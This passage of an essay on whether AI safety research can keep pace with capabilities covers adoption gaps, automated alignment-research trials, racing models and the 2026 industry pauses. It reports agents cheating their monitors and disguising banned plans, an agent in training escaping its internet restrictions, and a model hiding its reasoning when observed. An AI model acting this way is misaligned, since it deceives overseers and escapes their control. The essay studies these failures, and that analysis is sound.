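Resources matter less than how soon developers can use what researchers discover. The table estimates this delay by subtracting the date researchers published a method from the date of an early reported use on a frontier model. Both this estimate and the comparison with release dates are rough, and neither comes from the studies themselves.

| Method | First published | Early reported safety use | Gap |
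|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on a network's activations | October 2016 | Detecting misuse of Gemini, reported January 2026 | 9 years |
| Adding or subtracting a direction in a language model's activations | August 2023 | Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 25 months |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | September 2023 | Pre-release checks of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 24 months |
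| Circuit tracing with readable substitutes | March 2025 | Investigating Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 months |
| Monitoring a model's reasoning for cheating | March 2025 | Measuring deception in GPT-5, August 2025 | 5 months |
| Natural language autoencoders | 2026, after their first use | Investigating Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None |

The gaps shortened considerably, partly because companies now develop many of the methods themselves and can try them on their own models before telling anyone else. Probes are a special case because no models like Gemini existed to monitor in 2016. Companies may also have used some methods earlier without reporting it, which would make the true gaps shorter.

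Models arrived even faster. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with at least five other releases in between, an average gap of less than seven weeks. Circuit tracing took seven times as long as that to come into use, and sparse autoencoders took sixteen times as long. The three unreleased models that METR studied finished training at similar intervals.

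A gap of sixteen models overstates how far safety research falls behind, because many releases are modest updates and a method that works on one model usually needs only adjusting for the next. A fairer measure is how much capabilities grow during the delay. At METR's estimate of the new pace, an 11-month delay allows almost as much progress as 21 months did before October 2025. Shortening the gap from two years to less than one has therefore reduced safety research's lag by less than it seems.

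The table also leaves out methods that never came into use. Those that did may have been adopted long before they worked well. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate Opus 4.6 without knowing how often the autoencoders were wrong about a model's plans. A five-month gap shows that a company can adopt a method quickly, but learning how far to trust the method could take much longer.

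Anthropic's safety roadmap is one of the few places where a company has set a measurable goal and a deadline. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic committed to building, by 1 January 2027, a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people it rewards for doing so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of the planned ten and a half. Safety research can evidently move fast when the target is clear and much of the work can be automated. However, this goal concerned misuse by customers, where a successful attack is easy to recognize, and research on hidden deception has no target that clear.

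### Whether the work counts as safety

A system that automatically attacks filters improves when the model running it improves, so its success might reflect progress in capabilities more than progress in safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this problem in *Safetywashing*. The title is their term for presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

They first gave each of several dozen language models a capability score. They took the models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and found the single combination of these results that explained the most variation between models. Then they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation:

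$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on a test of truthfulness. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 0.9, and the truthfulness test adds little information beyond the capability score. If their ranks for resisting jailbreaks are 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, the sum is 22 and the correlation is −0.1, so the jailbreak test measures something that the capability score doesn't.

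Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rose with models' general capability. More capable models scored much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks was less closely tied to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report these correlations and concentrate on problems that wouldn't go away as models improved.

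Their test is useful for judging claims of progress, but it's a poor way to choose research. A correlation across existing models doesn't show that the safety gain is fake, since a model that knows more may really be more truthful. Some of the most useful safety work has also raised capability. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems pursue goals that people find hard to write down. When OpenAI applied it to language models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model was more truthful and more helpful. The method soon became central to ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race.

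A safety researcher could see that as a success or a warning. A piece of work helps with steering if it reduces danger more than its added capability increases it, and a correlation can't show whether it does. Probes for harmful requests look good by this standard, because they block misuse without making the model better at anything else. Interpretability that leads to better training methods is harder to judge.

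In the auditing experiments, for example, if a later Claude model replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as investigator and was better at finding the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, the success rate would rise even if nobody had improved the interpretability tools. That would still be good news, unless the models under inspection had become better at hiding things by the same amount. To measure progress in the tools, researchers would have to keep the investigator fixed and change only the tools. Nobody has a series of such measurements over several years, so safety research has no figure comparable to METR's 1.9.

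### What AI researchers expected

Without a direct measure, one can ask researchers what they expect. AI Impacts ran the largest such survey in autumn 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). The survey received 2,778 responses from people who had published at six leading AI venues, a response rate of about 15%. Many of the questions went only to random subsets of respondents.

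Only about 20% of survey respondents gave better than even odds that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. That standard of explanation is close to Amodei's goal for 2027.

The question sets a different standard from Amodei's. A developer's scanner could detect most problems even if ordinary users couldn't get true explanations, and users could get true explanations of everyday choices from a model with a rare hidden flaw. The respondents also answered before reasoning models and circuit tracing existed. Still, their pessimism has held up fairly well so far, since developers report that some of their newest models' reasoning has become harder to follow.

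Survey respondents also chose the pace of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in pace affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current pace and 38% faster progress. They agreed much more about AI safety research, which around 70% wanted society to prioritize more than it did.

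The survey had a response rate of 15%, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented, though it's unclear which side that would favour. The "current speed" that 27% of respondents preferred was the speed of 2023. By METR's estimates, a researcher who wanted progress to continue at that speed would, by late 2026, have had to favour slowing down, at least at Anthropic.

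## Using AI to speed up safety research

Training a safety researcher takes years, but a company can start a thousand copies of an AI model in an afternoon. People who think steering can keep up with capabilities therefore hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out the most prominent early plan for using AI to speed up safety research. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence. To check that the automated researcher was aligned, OpenAI would use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model, and train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. It gave itself four years,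 until July 2027.

The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, citing anonymous sources, that the team never got close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised, and that nobody told it whether this meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. Its end is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether the plan could have worked.

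Some former OpenAI researchers took up the idea again at Anthropic. In April 2026, Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the researchers leaving OpenAI, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The paper reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that made models less prone to flattery and political bias with little human help.

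### Ten flaws that benchmarks can measure

In the strongest trial, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten known flaws in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026).

| Flaw | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
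| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it represents as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
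| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each flaw, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. Monitors checked that the code matched the paper, used no benchmark data and didn't copy answers from a stronger model. If they approved the method, the agent trained the flawed model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to build on. The agent then started again, with notes on what it had already tried.

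The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

If a model resisted 60% of jailbreaks before training and 90% afterwards, training closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks for each flaw. The program combined the results with a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one benchmark lowered the score sharply. For example, if a method closes 75%, 75% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 52% but the geometric mean is 30%. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

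The agents reduced all ten flaws, including on benchmarks they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improved models also behaved better in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Their success therefore depended on people having already built several good tests for each flaw.

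Most of the methods were adapted from published ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the attempts involved training the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach based on research from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap that was closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each condition only once.

### The comparison with human researchers

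Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the flaws. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the flaws and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven flaws, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

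Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest between people and agents, because the people had to submit their ideas without trying them. The agents tested about 150 methods per flaw and could learn from every failure. On three of the seven flaws, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A researcher who had seen their idea fail could have adjusted it and tried again.

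Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours the agents. If the noise had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about five points too high. That is far too little to explain the difference on deception, but the chance to revise might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. At about $4 an hour per agent, a 48-hour search by five agents costs less than $1,000 in model time, not counting chips. One of the human researchers, at $150 an hour, would earn that in less than a day.

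In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair a slightly more capable model, which is closer to what steering would require. It spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an audit of the ten flaws to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on other tests.

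A monitor caught the agents cheating 39 times in 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. None of these cases produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. But the monitor may have missed others, and they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

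A more serious limitation is that benchmarks exist only for flaws that someone has noticed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is new or very rare. The ten flaws do not include passing every test and then pursuing a hidden aim, and training against visible deception might make a model that does this harder to catch. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it limits the claim to failures that researchers have already characterized well.

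### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no numerical measure to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the agents' answers. One paper, by a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and GPU time for experiments.

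The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas much like the authors' first ideas, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. After several of its detectors failed, the other agent concluded that no such detector could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses during the work. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, and both finished with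 more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the one question they gave it. The original authors spent months on their papers, but the unspent budgets suggest that a longer deadline would not have been enough.

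The results of the two trials are compatible. In Anthropic's trial, an agent learned soon after each half-hour of training whether its idea had worked. In the other trial, the agent had to decide for itself what counted as good evidence, and it judged badly.

In interpretability research, an AI agent can search for settings that make a probe more accurate, but finding out what a model's activations mean is a more open question. Even a clear score hasn't always been enough. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI model spend a night tuning three interpretability tools against one, and the tools still didn't improve predictions.

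### Which research people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, has made the most detailed case for automating safety research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge the results:

- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a measurement improved. Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark is an example.
- In normal science, people judge whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data. Most work on auditing games is like this.
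- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, because no experiment will settle the question in time. An example is deciding whether tests on today's models are good evidence about superintelligence.

His argument starts with the middle category. People have a good record of judging normal science, so they should be able to tell whether an AI is doing empirical safety research well, and train it to do better. They could then have it do much of this research, including experiments on how to judge harder work. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to identify correct results in it with help from an AI that hasn't seen the answers. If a method of using AI advice worked in many such trials, people would have some reason to trust that method on conceptual questions.

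The last step is the weakest, because a method that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them. Carlsmith accepts that people have a poor record of settling disputes in philosophy and forecasting. He thinks safe superintelligence will probably require some conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI able to do that research without first making major conceptual advances themselves.

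*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. People and AI systems might overlook the same errors, so the research would look convincing and developers would trust a model that was not aligned. Suppose a large body of automated research contains 20 serious mistakes and an AI reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving four. A second reviewer with independent weaknesses would leave about one, but a copy of the first might miss the same four. Benchmarks offer some protection, which is one reason Chen and colleagues chose flaws that benchmarks could measure.

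### Whether to trust a possibly misaligned researcher

The problem is harder if the automated researcher is itself misaligned. It could introduce subtle errors into safety research or withhold its best ideas, and people might not notice. Carlsmith hopes that such models won't arise by default, or that developers can detect and prevent them. Failing that, developers could try to get useful research from a model they don't trust, but he finds this "quite scary". People would have to judge the research well without relying on the model's good faith.

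Interpretability could also give developers some reason to trust a model's research when they can't check it directly, by showing what the model is trying to do. But they would need good interpretability tools before they could safely rely on AI to develop better ones. They can partly avoid this problem by starting with research whose results are easy to check. They would also have to monitor how AI agents work together, because Anthropic researchers have found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

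Some people reject this approach because they think AI won't be both useful and safe enough for the work until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith describes this view in *AI for AI safety*. He attributes a stronger version to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, in which ordinary people can't make that progress either, so humanity would need a long pause to enhance human intelligence. Chen and colleagues' results are evidence that today's AI can help with visible flaws. But people who hold this view are mainly worried about problems that no benchmark measures, and the trial didn't test those.

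### Whether automation favours safety or capabilities

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they already help develop the next models. If models help capabilities research more than alignment research, automation will widen the gap between the two.

Capabilities research is mostly easier to check than safety research, which gives it an advantage. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that companies can measure capabilities by an objective standard such as revenue, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Capabilities researchers can also learn from a failed training run and try again, while a mistake in a safety assessment might be irreversible. Carlsmith replies that capabilities research needs judgement too, so companies have a commercial reason to make AI better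 at work that is hard to check. His point is fair, and both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial suggest that the problem is general. But companies might not solve it until their models are already dangerous.

Even a modest difference in how much work people must do themselves could matter a great deal. If people must do a share *h* of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

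$$\frac{1}{h+\dfrac{1-h}{k}}$$

Suppose AI works 20 times faster than people, but people must still do 10% of capabilities research and half of safety research. Capabilities research would then go about 6.9 times faster, and safety research only about 1.9 times faster. Under the timelines Amodei gave in 2025, AI would have to speed up safety research at least 2.5 times as much as capabilities research for his scanner to arrive first. In this example, that would require cutting people's share of safety research from half to less than 1%.

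These shares are invented, and the formula assumes that AI must wait while people work. Carlsmith suggests that AI could continue its research while people check it and step in only when they find a problem. That would save time if mistakes were rare or easy to undo. Capabilities research also has delays, because experiments on large models need a lot of computing power. Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less.

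The trial on the ten flaws supports him, since each attempt took half an hour on a single chip. But Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when an agent works for days. If one test took two days, five agents would finish only five tests in the time they had for about 150. Safety research would then need a much larger share of a company's computing power, which the company's leaders could refuse. OpenAI's refusals to the Superalignment team show the risk of relying on leaders' promises. Companies have more reason to pay for correcting flaws that customers notice, such as hallucination, than for research on rare or hidden ones.

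In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline. The new target covers AI research in general, so OpenAI could meet it with a system that was much better at making AI more capable than at aligning it.

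There are reasons to doubt how close this is. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but didn't mention this in the 81-page system card. Their own trial suggests that the intern's limitation to well-defined tasks matters. The trial is weak evidence about 2028, though, because models could improve a lot by then, especially if the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic continues.

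It will also matter whether AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI can greatly improve safety research but can't yet overpower people despite their precautions. This period might be very short or never occur, since a model able to do excellent alignment research would probably also be good at deceiving its overseers and building its successors.

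If there is such a period, it would be a good time to slow down, because each extra month would give developers a month of fast AI research as well as human research. Carlsmith says that time still matters even if AI does nearly all the alignment work. But waiting for the best moment is risky, and he concedes that people are right to be sceptical of a plan to go as fast as possible until AI is almost dangerous and slow down only at the last moment. A company that has never slowed down may be unable to do so then, and earlier slowdowns, though less well timed, would at least give it practice.

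## The slowdowns of 2026 and what was done with the time

Anthropic and OpenAI got some of that practice in 2026, when each paused or delayed part of its training. The pauses were short, but they give some idea of what companies do with extra time and how hard it is for them to take it.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused.

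In his first pacing essay, Amodei recalls thinking that slowing down made little sense, because it was unclear how anyone would use the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

The letter proposed uses for the time, including shared safety rules, outside audits and research on making existing systems easier to interpret. Some research on the weak models of 2023, such as early work on sparse autoencoders, also turned out to be useful. But researchers did this work without a pause, so it's hard to say how much more a pause would have produced.

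By September 2026 Amodei thought that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He now saw current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models became critically capable.

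The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the co-founder's proposed uses for the time: better-run operations, alignment with human values, interpretability and more thorough testing. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had a longer list that included much better interpretability, more automated alignment research, practice for outside auditors, and detailed investigations of individual incidents.

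A year or two would not be enough to build the full "MRI for AI" that Amodei once wanted. By his 2025 estimate, it was still three and a half to eight and a half years away when he wrote the essay. His argument therefore depends on partial progress being very valuable, or on AI speeding up the research.

### Three steps, then five principles

Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators about the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Infobae notes that this would need a US antitrust waiver, since competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking the law.

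The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. According to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei described four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI help with biological weapons up to a full pause. One level was a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thought this was barely possible and compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

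He did not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones were free to continue. The Indian Express reports that he wanted to use chip controls and better protection against theft to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, so that both sides would have more room to negotiate limits later.

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei still rejected a halt. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. (He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.) But he was now convinced that developers must "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". He proposed that an American law on frontier AI include five things:

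- Risk assessments. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that companies would assess a model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release.
- Testing and audits by the government or licensed organizations, with a regulator able to ban the release of a dangerous model.
- Embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
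- Pacing of the frontier itself.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of the essay, strongly supports both positions.

The speed limit is the most concrete proposal for slowing down. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which it can still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work.

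Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that the critical period of self-improvement lasts six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days each generation would then add up to 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's year or two. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can continue its capabilities research with the previous model while it waits. Even so, a 60-day wait would leave time for a two-month safety evaluation of each generation.

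### Why the leader cuts corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the pressure against slowing down in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

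A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if anyone causes one. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will leave the leader alone as long as the second figure is at least as high, so the leader can afford

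$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}\quad\text{(or 1, if this is greater than 1)}$$

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.5, the leader can make its AI completely safe.

The formula supports Amodei's idea of using a lead to work on safety, but it also implies that the chip controls in his plan won't make the leader safer if they raise enmity by the same proportion as the lead. For example, if they raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

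The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1.

| | Teams know nobody's skill, including their own | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity of 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity of 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller. So does knowing how far along rivals are, which Armstrong and his colleagues found surprising. Teams that know they are almost level will give up nearly all their safety to get ahead, while a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand has less reason to think a small cut in safety will decide the race. This somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to keep METR from publishing how the company sped up its research.

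The model assumes a single race with one prize, and teams that understand the risk exactly. Real developers can release one AI system after another, sign agreements and be wrong about the danger. The model is a good explanation of why a small lead gives a company little room for caution, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

In a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, losing control can do more harm than winning does good. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the runner-up sprints to catch up. This ends when the runner-up becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper's columnist complains that Amodei's first essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with China.

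### When it pays to wait

Carlsmith thinks people make the problem look harder than it is when they treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

How a country should act depends on how much it minds a world led by its rival. Suppose it values a world it leads at 1, a shared one at 0.7 and one its rival leads at 0.4 (these values are invented). If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because winning gives it 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and losing gives it 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the rival waits, the country should wait too, because waiting gives it 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and rushing gives it 0.5. Each side therefore wants to do what the other does, and trust can be enough to keep both of them slow.

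But if the country values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11, and a shared world still halfway between that and a world it leads itself, it would rush even if its rival waited. So a leader who thinks that losing the race means losing everything can create an avoidable prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith also warns that someone who doesn't believe in the risk will rush whatever others do.

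Carlsmith calls slowing down for safety "capability restraint". One company can do it alone by "burning a lead", which means using its advantage over competitors to spend more time on safety. It can also drop out of the race, but the companies that stay in remain just as dangerous. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make at least as detailed a case for safety as nuclear plant operators and airlines do now.

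Carlsmith takes the costs of restraint seriously. International limits could concentrate power in whoever enforces them, and an unwise slowdown could let authoritarian states get ahead. Chips and ideas could pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. A badly run pause could also create a political backlash without making anyone safer. He still thinks governments should "build the brakes", so that they can stop if the evidence becomes more worrying.

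In late July 2026, many AI company employees made a similar request in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Mowshowitz explains that it asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Dean W. Ball, who signed it, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one.

### What the companies paused

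OpenAI paused parts of its training in August, after the Hugging Face attack and after finding that its new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the dates. Anthropic described a smaller pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

| Company | What it paused or delayed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
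| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training tasks | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Announced by 25 September, with no fixed end date |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | From November to January at the earliest |

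The September pause had the widest scope. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards. News came within days that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from vast amounts of data. UA.News reports that no incident caused the delay and that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safeguards by January.

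These pauses are evidence that slowdowns are possible despite competition, but weaker evidence that long ones are. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

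Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its IPO prospectus on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company delayed something. Anthropic still released its products on time, including Claude Opus 5.5, which came out ten days after the first pacing essay.

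Amodei wrote that Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year by holding back Mythos from February to June, and that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. That is what Carlsmith means by burning a lead, though Anthropic delayed a release and kept developing new models.

### What they did with the time

OpenAI used its August pause to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez reports that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI began releasing it anyway on 3 September.

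More time for testing helps little when the model recognizes the tests. OpenAI's testers needed better evidence from inside the model, or tests it couldn't recognize, and researchers are unlikely to develop either in a few weeks. The August pause might have helped more if better tools had been ready when it began.

Anthropic moved staff to safety teams and put much of its effort into security. UA.News reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and started replacing outside software with its own. This makes the models harder to steal, which matters for pacing because a thief would not have to follow the company's waiting periods. But this work isn't the alignment research that Amodei wanted an extra year or two for. The engineers who changed teams may produce some of that research, though six weeks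 is very little time to learn a new field and make discoveries in it.

METR estimated that in the same months, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. To return to its old rate by pausing alone, Anthropic would have to stop all capabilities work for half of every year. It delayed only one kind of training, for six weeks, which is less than a quarter of that time. Anthropic therefore still sped up in 2026, though perhaps less than it would have without the delay.

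### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has gone furthest with the first step of Amodei's plan. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

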